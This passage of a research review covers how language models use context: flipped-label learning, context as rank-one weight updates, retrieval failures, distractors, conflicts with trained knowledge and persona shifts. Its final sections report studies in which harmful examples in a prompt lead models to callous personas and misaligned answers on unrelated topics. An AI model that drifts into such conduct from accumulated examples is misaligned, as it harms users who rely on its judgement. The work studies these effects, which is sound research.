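| *P* (meanings) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Flipped-label margin | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |

As models grow, the examples and the words' meanings both influence the answer more, but the influence of the examples grows faster. Even the smallest model has readers, brakes and a gate, so larger models can follow flipped labels without a new mechanism. The heads that hold back the words' meanings also become stronger as models grow. However, these results come from one family of models, and the margin for the 1.7-billion-parameter model is not clearly different from zero.

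The balance between the two influences could also explain why other studies seem to disagree. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, while *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters improved when given examples with flipped labels. Both can be true if the examples shift a small model's answer without fully overriding the labels' usual meanings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which treats examples as evidence that updates a model's beliefs, found that a model needed many more examples to follow flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

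### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a transformer block given a context produces the same output as the same block without the context but with slightly different weights.

A block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. Let *x* be the token at which the model makes its prediction. *A*(*x*) is the output of the attention layer without the context, and *A*(*C*, *x*) is its output with the context *C*. The equivalent change to the weights is:

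Δ*W* = *W* · [*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)] · *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *A*(*x*) cancels the denominator, because *A*(*x*)ᵀ · *A*(*x*) equals ‖*A*(*x*)‖². This leaves:

(*W* + Δ*W*) · *A*(*x*) = *W* · *A*(*C*, *x*)

The rest of the MLP therefore receives the same numbers in both cases and produces the same output. Δ*W* is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so its rank is one, the lowest possible for a nonzero change.

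For a two-dimensional example, let *W* have rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and suppose the context changes the attention output from *A*(*x*) = (1, 1) to *A*(*C*, *x*) = (3, 1).

1. The context has added (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).
2. Multiplying *W* by (2, 0) gives (2, 2).
3. Multiplying the column (2, 2) by the row (1, 1) gives a matrix in which every entry is 2. Dividing by ‖*A*(*x*)‖² = 2 makes every entry of Δ*W* equal to 1.
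4. *W* + Δ*W* has the rows (2, 1) and (2, 3). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 5).
5. Multiplying the original *W* by (3, 1) also gives (3, 5).

In real transformers, some of the attention output also bypasses the MLP, so an exact match needs a second adjustment. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position and to later blocks, and tested it on small transformers trained for linear regression.

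In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the equivalence between context and weight updates to the designs behind models such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They asked Gemma 3 to give a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and calculated new weights for each token of the reply. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original model had with the prompt. With 16-bit arithmetic, their basic method matched 87.5% of the tokens, and a more stable version matched all of them.

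### Why this is not the same as training

The change depends on the question as well as the context. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second question, *x*′, has an attention output of (1, −1) without the context and (1, 3) with it. The correct result with the context is *W* · (1, 3) = (1, 7). But the weights calculated for the first question give (1, −1), the same result as the original weights without the context, so the second question needs its own Δ*W*.

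This dependence on the question offers a way to think about the reversal curse. A fine-tuned model has to use the same weights whether a question gives Novak's name or her duty, while a memo in the prompt acts like a different weight change for each question. But the theorem doesn't explain why ordinary training fails on the reversed question.

The model also never calculates Δ*W* or changes its stored weights. A researcher can calculate Δ*W* only after running the model on the context, because the formula contains *A*(*C*, *x*). Once the document is no longer in the prompt, the model keeps nothing from it.

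Since the formula is an identity, it holds even for a network with random weights, whose answers would be useless. It therefore cannot explain why context improves an answer. Goldwaser and colleagues similarly argue that being able to express context as a weight change does not show that a transformer learns by making one.

Dherin and colleagues tried to find a single change that works for many questions. They fitted it to up to 100 questions about one context, and the changed model's predictions for new questions were close to those of the original model given the context. But the model had only one block and was trained on linear regression. Like context distillation, the method requires choosing suitable questions in advance.

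### The gradient-descent account

According to an earlier, stronger theory, in-context learning is a form of training. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as implicit fine-tuning by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in ordinary training.

The argument is clearest for linear attention, a simplified version in which the attention weights don't have to add up to one. If example *i* has the key *kᵢ* and the value *vᵢ*, the examples add the following to the output for a query *q*:

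Σᵢ *vᵢ* (*kᵢ* · *q*) = (Σᵢ *vᵢ kᵢ*ᵀ) *q*

The examples therefore act like a matrix that multiplies the query. Now take a linear model that predicts *y* from *x* as *Wx*. One step of gradient descent on its squared error changes *W* by:

−η Σᵢ (*W xᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *xᵢ*ᵀ

Both matrices are sums with one product per example, and they are identical if the keys are the inputs and the values are suitably scaled prediction errors. In 2022, von Oswald et al. and Akyürek et al. used this kind of reasoning to show that transformers with the right weights can perform gradient descent on regression problems.

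Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, reply that showing a transformer can learn in context by gradient descent doesn't show that language models do. The models in those demonstrations either had weights set by hand or were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built construction also requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, which is far from true of LLaMA.

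The effect of example order is another argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer considerably. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found them much less sensitive to it than in-context learning.

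They also compared prompting and fine-tuning directly on LLaMA-7B, using the same one to eight examples for each. The ten most probable next tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. This is evidence against a general equivalence, but it doesn't rule out gradient descent in some small part of the network, since testing every possible part was infeasible.

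Dherin and colleagues also express their weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but point out that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written this way. They have stronger evidence from a transformer trained on linear regression, where these changes pointed in similar directions to those from fine-tuning. For the "foo" and "bar" prompts, Gao and Gao found a lookup in memory and nothing resembling a gradient step. The reversal curse is also hard to reconcile with a strict equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent.

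### Facts in retrieved prose

The "foo" and "bar" circuit suggests how a model could use a retrieved passage. Some heads would attach keys to its information as the model processes the passage, and others would copy from the positions whose keys match the question. This works only if the keys contain what the question is about.

Researchers have direct evidence that models copy from long texts. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes an experiment that hides an answer among irrelevant passages and records where each attention head attends as the model writes the answer. The heads that most often attend to the exact token the model is producing are called "retrieval heads". This test only detects word-for-word copying and can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies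 the active heads separately for each step of an answer.

The circuit does not cover the order of information in the refund memo. In the labelled examples, the label comes after its sentence, so the label's position can hold the sentence's class. In the memo, Novak's name comes before her duty, and the position of her name cannot contain information about later words. The network might instead store her name at a later word, such as "refunds", or find it in several steps, but these experiments do not show which.

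The memo also names Novak only once, and nothing in it repeats the way a label does. If reading a fact required the same gate, a single memo would rarely be enough. Yet models very reliably answer questions about single statements in their prompts, so they must have some other way to recognise that a passage is worth reading. Gao and Gao suggest that a signal like their gate could help a model decide whether to consult its context, but they tested it only on labelled examples.

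Copying the name is also only part of the task. The circuit for labelled sentences has no step for comparing £620 with £500, choosing between the current memo and last year's policy, or choosing between a passage and what the model learned in training.

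## When retrieved passages help, distract or override trained knowledge

A refund memo can change a chatbot's answer only if the search finds it. Even then, the chatbot may overlook the memo, follow last year's policy instead, or give an answer it learned in training.

### Finding the passage

Losing a relevant passage matters most when the model depends on it. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with three newer search methods and examined 424 cases in which the new method left no relevant passage in the top ten results. With the keyword results, the model had already answered wrongly in 345 of these cases. It had answered correctly in the other 79, and 76 of those answers became wrong after the switch.

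An agent that chooses which search results to read can answer wrongly even when the search finds a relevant document. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traced 79 wrong answers from a search agent running on GPT-5.5. The search found no relevant document in only 3 cases. In 53 cases the results included a relevant document but the agent didn't open or cite it, and in 23 the agent opened or cited one and still gave the wrong answer.

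*The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that, among irrelevant passages, those near the top of the results had the most potential to mislead a model. A passage ranks highly because it resembles an answer, which also makes it a convincing distraction, as last year's refund policy would be for a question about the current one.

### Position in the prompt

In 2024 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used a passage best when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt, and much less well when it was in the middle. This became known as the "lost in the middle" effect. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes one proposed cause, that tokens at the two ends attract attention whatever they contain.

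The effect of a document's position is now small in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested one relevant document at five different positions among 20. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but by only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, chance may account for some of the 2.1-point gap. Position mattered more in some other languages, with a gap of 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These models answered without reasoning first. Position made almost no difference for models that reason at length.

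Position also matters less in real systems than in tests that move one good passage among poor ones. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that searches rank both relevant and highly distracting passages near the top. A favourable position therefore increases the influence of both, and the effects largely cancel out.

### Long contexts and competing passages

Many models do worse as the context grows, which is often called "context rot". *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, and most models invented more answers. But a longer collection usually contains more text that resembles the answer, so the result doesn't show whether length itself was the cause.

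In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) separated the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of its content. The model had to recall an invented fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821," from a prompt otherwise filled with either neutral text, such as random words, or statements about other secret codes. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96–100% with neutral text at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but 11–21% with the other codes.

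Liu's explanation is that similar statements compete for attention. The share of a head's attention that goes to the evidence is:

*a*\* = e^*s*\* / (e^*s*\* + Σⱼ e^*sⱼ*)

Here *s*\* is the match score of the evidence and each *sⱼ* is the score of another token. If the evidence scores 10, a thousand neutral tokens that score 0 leave it 96% of the attention, but five near-copies that score 9 leave it only 35%. Across five models with up to three billion parameters, the logarithm of the measured attention share accounted for 35–58% of the variation in how much the models' predictions worsened, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2–8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

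However, the experiment exaggerates the models' failure. Most of the drop in accuracy came from prompts that gave several different codes for the river without marking which was correct. Even a perfect reader would be right only half the time with one rival code, and about 2% of the time with the fifty or so in the longest prompts. Codes for things other than the river, which leave the question answerable, lowered accuracy only slightly, but Liu could test those separately only in prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

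The result for neutral text is better evidence, and it conflicts with an earlier experiment by Du and colleagues. They hid the added text from attention but kept the relevant text in its original numbered positions, and accuracy still fell. When Liu hid neutral text in this way, Qwen's accuracy fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same text did no harm when visible. The unnatural gap in the position numbers, rather than length, therefore probably caused the drop. Some kinds of padding do reduce accuracy on harder questions. On a set of exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

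More realistic distractors can do much of their harm even when there are few of them. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the proportion of hard distractors around a relevant passage and found that much of the total drop in performance came with the first 10%. Larger models are vulnerable too. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Its score fell from 87.3% to 85.0% with a random document added, but to 37.4% with a distractor written for the question. On the same test, gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.0% to 74.0% with the random document and 64.3% with the written distractor, so models differ in how much each kind of distractor harms them.

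With newer models, average accuracy can hide the effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four tests and asked each question 20 times with and without them. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any test, but its accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points after a correction for random variation, and Mistral Large 3's fell by as much as 53. The questions with large drops were almost entirely different for each model, so removing a few difficult questions would not fix the problem. The models used little or no reasoning in these tests, and more reasoning reduced the instability.

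In long tasks, a model may stop making good use of its context well before the window is full. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four leading models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers at that stage. But shortening the context does not always help. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents' success fell as the number of dependent steps in a task grew, rather than as the context got longer, and it fell faster when the researchers shortened the context.

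### Whether the passage is enough

A passage can be relevant without containing enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues, in *Sufficient Context* (2024), found that models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of these answers to trained knowledge. In other cases, the passage supplied a missing link or clarified an ambiguous question.

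Models often fail to adjust when the evidence is insufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports Joren and colleagues' finding that small models made mistakes or declined to answer even with sufficient context, while large models answered when they should have declined.

A developer can instruct the model to decline to answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that in Setiawan's experiments, this instruction worked well for small models when evidence was missing, but not when the evidence was misleading. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), the misleading evidence was a relevant passage with the correct answer replaced by a plausible wrong one. Such a passage still appears to answer the question, so little in it would prompt the model to decline.

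### When retrieval makes a small model worse

Retrieval can help a model answer questions it couldn't answer alone, but it can also make the model miss questions it would have answered correctly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, March 2026) measured both effects. Pandey first asked small models questions without passages and called a question "known" if the model answered correctly. He then asked the questions again, once with passages from an ordinary search and once with a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

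| Questions | Share of all questions | No passages | Ordinary search | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 81.5% | 0% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Known | 18.5% | 100% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Ordinary search raised accuracy by 8.0 points on unknown questions and lowered it by 51.2 points on known ones. Weighting each change by its share of the questions gives the net effect:

(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points

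Retrieval therefore reduced overall accuracy from 18.5% to about 15.5%. With passages guaranteed to contain the answer, the same calculation gives a gain of 4.2 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, ordinary search would help a model that could answer fewer than 13.5% of the questions without retrieval and harm one that could answer more.

Pandey concludes that small models cannot make good use of passages, but the test conditions were unfavourable. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the search put a passage containing the answer among its top five for 16% of questions. The guaranteed passages only had to contain the words of the answer, so a passage could mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. The scoring also rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and accepting those would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

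Some of the harm may come from instructions to rely on the passages. Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model that was instructed to answer only from its context. The model scored 77.6% with retrieved passages, compared with 83.7% when it had no passages and could use its own knowledge. With irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every time. The test had only 37 different questions, but it shows that an instruction can stop a model from giving an answer it could otherwise produce. This doesn't fully explain Pandey's results. When he instructed a three-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, its accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the usual instruction and 19.5% without retrieval.

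A system could avoid some of the loss by retrieving only when it expects a benefit. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), one measure of a Falcon model's answer quality was 0.31 without retrieval and 0.39 with it. Choosing the better option for every question would have given 0.48, which is an upper limit because a real system has to guess which option is better.

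### The same measurement on larger models

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, make nearly the same comparison for larger models. They asked the models 700 multiple-choice exam questions without passages, with correct passages, and with passages altered to support a wrong answer.

| Model | No passages | Correct passages | Passages supporting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% |
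| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% |

With correct passages, Claude Opus 4.6 got only 0.3% of the questions wrong, so the passages can have turned almost none of its otherwise correct answers into wrong ones. The net gain from retrieval was 21.1 points. Conditions were ideal because a language model had written the passages from the test questions and their correct answers.

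Llama 3.1 8B gained 56 points in this test. In Pandey's test, the same model fell from 24.0% without retrieval to 17.5% with ordinary search. The quality of the passages and the form of the test therefore probably explain much of the harm Pandey found, and more of it than model size does.

Yang and colleagues also report that replacing the passages with filler meant to be uninformative did little harm, but this part of the test is unreliable. Opus scored more than 99% with the filler and 78.6% with no passages, so the filler must have kept clues to the answers.

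A large model can also draw the wrong conclusion from genuine, relevant documents. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether research ideas were new, and retrieving related papers turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones. In some cases the model matched each part of an idea to a different paper and decided the idea was a straightforward combination. Without the papers, it had often recognised that the parts were familiar and still judged the combination to be new.

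### Three kinds of conflict with trained knowledge

The altered passages in *RAGStress* contradicted many answers that the models knew. Studies of such conflicts have reached very different conclusions about which source wins. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that they tested models in three different situations, which he calls regimes:

1. **A single source.** The prompt gives a statement that contradicts the model's trained knowledge and then asks the question. The main influence is how coherent and convincing the statement is.
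2. **Competing sources.** The model first answers from trained knowledge. The next message presents a source that disagrees and repeats the question. The main influence is how well the model knows the fact.
3. **An instruction to use one source.** The prompt tells the model to rely only on the document or only on its own knowledge. The main influence is the instruction.

He tested the first two with 450 questions, many about films and books, and the third with 100 of them. Each false statement used an incorrect name of the same kind as the correct one, such as another director. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement.

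| Model | Statement alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, every model followed the false statement almost every time. The instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. Gemini, for example, rarely kept its earlier answer but usually ignored the document when told to.

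How the prompt presents the model's earlier answer also matters. GPT-5.5 followed the conflicting statement 98.2% of the time when the prompt told it what it had answered before, but 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

The models were right on only 40–62% of the questions without a document, so they sometimes replaced one wrong answer with another, and these rates don't measure how often they dropped correct answers. DeepSeek's low rates after it had answered don't mean that it usually kept its first answer, since about a quarter of the time it gave neither that answer nor the document's. The claim about convincing statements rests on earlier studies, because Jeripity Venkata did not vary how convincing the statements were.

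### What shifts the balance

In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with another and found that models still gave their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues had a language model write a fluent passage supporting a false answer, and models followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, since a passage with one changed name still contains details that fit the original name. The studies also used different models, so this may not be the whole explanation.

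Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested coherence more directly. They gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." Replacing the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points.

**Confidence in the trained answer.** Models are less likely to give up well-known facts. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the odds that a model followed the false statement fell by 31–40% with each 2.7-fold increase in visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models also stuck to their trained answers more often, partly because the smallest models had never learned many of the facts. A fact's popularity made no difference in their largest model, Qwen3-32B, perhaps because it had learned even the rare facts well.

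Models may also resist contradicting evidence more on questions that require reasoning than on questions about single facts. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models evidence against their correct answers. The models kept those answers 13.4% of the time for facts about people and things, and 28.4% for questions that need several steps of reasoning. However, the reasoning questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model could more easily return to its original answer by chance.

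When several retrieved passages agree, trained knowledge has less influence. Jeripity Venkata cites 2022 work by Chen and colleagues in which models given 50 to 100 retrieved passages gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. Correct passages can help even when they are a minority of those retrieved. In *RAGStress*, Opus still scored 95.0% when about 79% of the retrieved passages were altered, although half of the kinds of alteration left the correct answer in place.

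A user's claim is also part of the context and can outweigh good evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence while a user insisted on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 67 questions that gpt-oss no longer answered correctly, it refused to answer 34 and gave the user's answer to only 19.

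Small changes to a question's wording can affect the answer as much as the evidence does. Rewriting the question as a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave its trained answer by 95 percentage points. Adding unrelated text can also have a large effect. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which one model followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate in several other models. A single figure for how much a model relies on its context is therefore of little use without the exact prompt.

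### Heads and layers involved in a conflict

Researchers think the MLPs hold much of a model's trained knowledge, so when the context contradicts that knowledge, the conflict is partly between the MLPs and the attention heads. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found this division in models that process images as well as text. When a picture contradicted general knowledge, attention pushed the model towards the answer that matched the picture, and the MLPs pushed it towards the trained answer. A small group of heads in the upper layers largely determined which answer the model gave.

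In text models, Jin and colleagues identified some attention heads that mainly pass on information from the context and others that mainly support recall of trained knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes how switching off selected heads made a model rely more on one source or the other. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced a related finding that strengthening or weakening certain heads changed how often a model gave the true answer instead of the false one in its prompt.

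Fouilhé and colleagues describe a study in which "context heads" and "memory heads" swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore an unreliable way to control a model.

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to find out at which layer a preference appears. This method treats the hidden state at each layer as if it were the last and reads off the predicted answer. In every model family they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The network may begin to form the preference in earlier layers, before the logit lens can detect it.

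Models may also have a more general control over whether they use the context or their own knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes work by Minder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to use either source and found a single direction in one layer's hidden state that worked like a dial between the two. If models without this fine-tuning have something similar, it could help explain why a one-sentence instruction has such a large effect.

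### Why models seem both too trusting and too stubborn

When models are reported to "ignore" their context, they have sometimes failed to find or extract the answer. On Pandey's unknown questions, the model did not have a correct answer of its own. Such failures call for a better passage or a more capable model. When a model has read a clear passage and still gives its trained answer, an instruction about which source to trust is more likely to help.

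Findings that models accept supplied text too readily come mostly from short prompts containing one clear statement about a fact the model has learned only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly all such statements about films and books. Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same generation, resisted most of the false passages in *RAGStress*, but those passages concerned exam questions, which a model can often answer by reasoning without the passage.

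The same reliance on retrieved passages makes retrieval useful. The models in Zhao and colleagues' study corrected about 81% of their wrong factual answers when they received correct evidence. Making a model rely less on retrieved passages would protect it from false ones, including those from the live web, but would also make it less likely to accept a correction.

The model learned no answer in training that could conflict with the refund memo, so the main source of conflict is last year's policy. Liu cites research in which earlier values of a fact interfered with recall of the latest one, and accuracy fell towards zero as updates accumulated. A company that often reassigns refunds would therefore do better to remove old memos from the collection than to rely on the model to pick the newest.

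## How accumulated context shifts a model's conduct

The refund memo gives the wholesaler's chatbot a fact. Suppose its prompt also contains fifty old emails in which staff grant refunds without asking for a receipt. The chatbot may stop asking for receipts too, even though the staff never wrote that receipts don't matter, because the emails are examples of how people in its position behave. Context can therefore change a model's conduct as well as the facts it gives, sometimes in harmful ways.

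### Examples as evidence for a persona

One theory treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about what kind of character the model should play. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, expresses this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Let *c* be a persona, such as a callous one, and *c*′ the model's usual behaviour. Then:

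odds of *c* after the examples = odds of *c* before × [ *p*(examples | *c*) / *p*(examples | *c*′) ]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If all the examples were independent and equally strong evidence, ten would add ten times as much as one. In practice later examples add less, so the theory replaces the number of examples, *N*, with a power of *N*:

log-odds of *c* = *b* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

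Here *b* is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their effect. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts the result into a probability. In the theory, this probability is called the model's "belief" in the persona, but it is measured only through the model's answers.

For example, let *b* be −4, γ be 1 and α be 0.5, so that *N*^(1−α) is the square root of *N*:

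| Examples | Evidence added | Log-odds | Probability of acting like the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.98 |

The model's conduct hardly changes at first, then shifts quickly and levels off, although the same rule applies throughout. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, at (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples, which is 16 here. If safety training lowered *b* to −6, it would take 36 examples. Taken literally, the formula implies that such training can only postpone the shift, because enough examples will overcome any starting log-odds.

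Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory with questionnaires. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona. The five main personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist and two kinds of nihilist. The fitting answer was "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing. Another test used sentences from financial news with their sentiment labels switched around. The three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, had seven to nine billion parameters.

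The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden state while it runs. They calculated the vector by comparing average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts. In the theory, steering adds a constant to the log-odds. Adding 2 in the example above would reduce the tipping point from 16 examples to 4.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and the predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it, but used the same model and personas. The formula can therefore fill gaps in a set of measurements, but this result doesn't show that anyone could predict the tipping point for a new persona without measuring that persona first. Answering a questionnaire like a narcissist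 is also different from acting like one in a real task.

### Whether the updates are Bayesian

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence for Bayesian updating, since many other processes produce one. The exponent α also departs from the ideal, because it would be zero for a perfect reasoner with independent examples.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) made a more direct test in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. One item concerned whether a speaker's favourite author was William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was that the speaker preferred "social observers". The researchers measured how probable a model considered this evidence for a fan of each author, used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far the evidence should shift the model's odds between the two authors, and compared the result with the actual shift.

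Across 6,460 such comparisons, the expected and actual shifts had a correlation of 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the actual shifts were typically less than half as large as expected. Larger models came closer to the shifts the theorem predicts, but every model tested updated too little. The study covered only models without fine-tuning, with up to about 14 billion parameters.

Two models can also make the same prediction but respond very differently to new evidence. An ideal reasoner who began with no preference would estimate a 50% chance of heads both for a coin that has landed heads once in two tosses and for one that has landed heads 20 times in 40. One more head would raise the estimate to 60% for the first coin but only 51% for the second.

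In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models hold a prediction. They gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, followed by 16 new tosses. From the change in each model's prediction, they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The correct answer is 64 for both forms. The models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the count as worth 9 to 151. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. When the models first reasoned and wrote out the counts, they treated both forms as worth 58 to 67 tosses.

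This may matter for chatbots that replace a long conversation with a summary. The next reply could be the same as it would have been with the full conversation, but later messages could sway the model much more or much less easily. Li and colleagues also found that steering could give a model the same prediction as a list of tosses, but in two models 16 new tosses undid it. Steering and examples may therefore be less interchangeable than the formula suggests.

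### Belief or copying

A model might also follow examples by copying patterns, without any general representation of a persona. The circuit for labelled examples works in roughly this way, by looking up earlier labels and copying them.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 words in either a grid or a ring and gave the model long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. A model can continue such a sequence by remembering which words have followed which, or by working out the layout. When the prompt mixed sequences from the two layouts in equal parts, the model's hidden states represented each layout separately, which simple copying would not be expected to produce.

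The researchers then inserted a hidden state from one layout while the model was processing a sequence from the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the first layout's neighbours. It also raised the probability of some neighbours that had never appeared next to each other in the second prompt. The paper concludes that copying and a representation of the overall structure work together.

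That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one model and one artificial task. One of the paper's measures, which should fall as neighbouring words become closer together in the hidden states, instead rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the context grew. The formula could be accurate whichever mechanism is responsible, because it describes what a model does.

### Harmful examples in the prompt and in training

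A model fine-tuned on harmful behaviour in one area can also behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used 1,089 to 1,247 harmful examples for each of medicine, finance and sport. Models fine-tuned on such narrow data gave harmful answers about distant subjects, including relationships, gender roles and politics.

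The same thing can happen in context with far fewer examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice in the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it unrelated questions, for instance about philosophy or its wishes. The table shows how often its answers were misaligned:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Finance | Sport |
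|---|---|---|
| As examples of how an assistant answers | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| As documents to consult | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The advice was the same in both rows, so the presentation made the difference. The researchers also varied the content and the presentation separately. The rate reached 54.3% when the text was harmful and the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue, but was 1.4% or lower when either condition was missing. A language model graded the answers, and human graders who didn't know which prompt had produced them found the same pattern.

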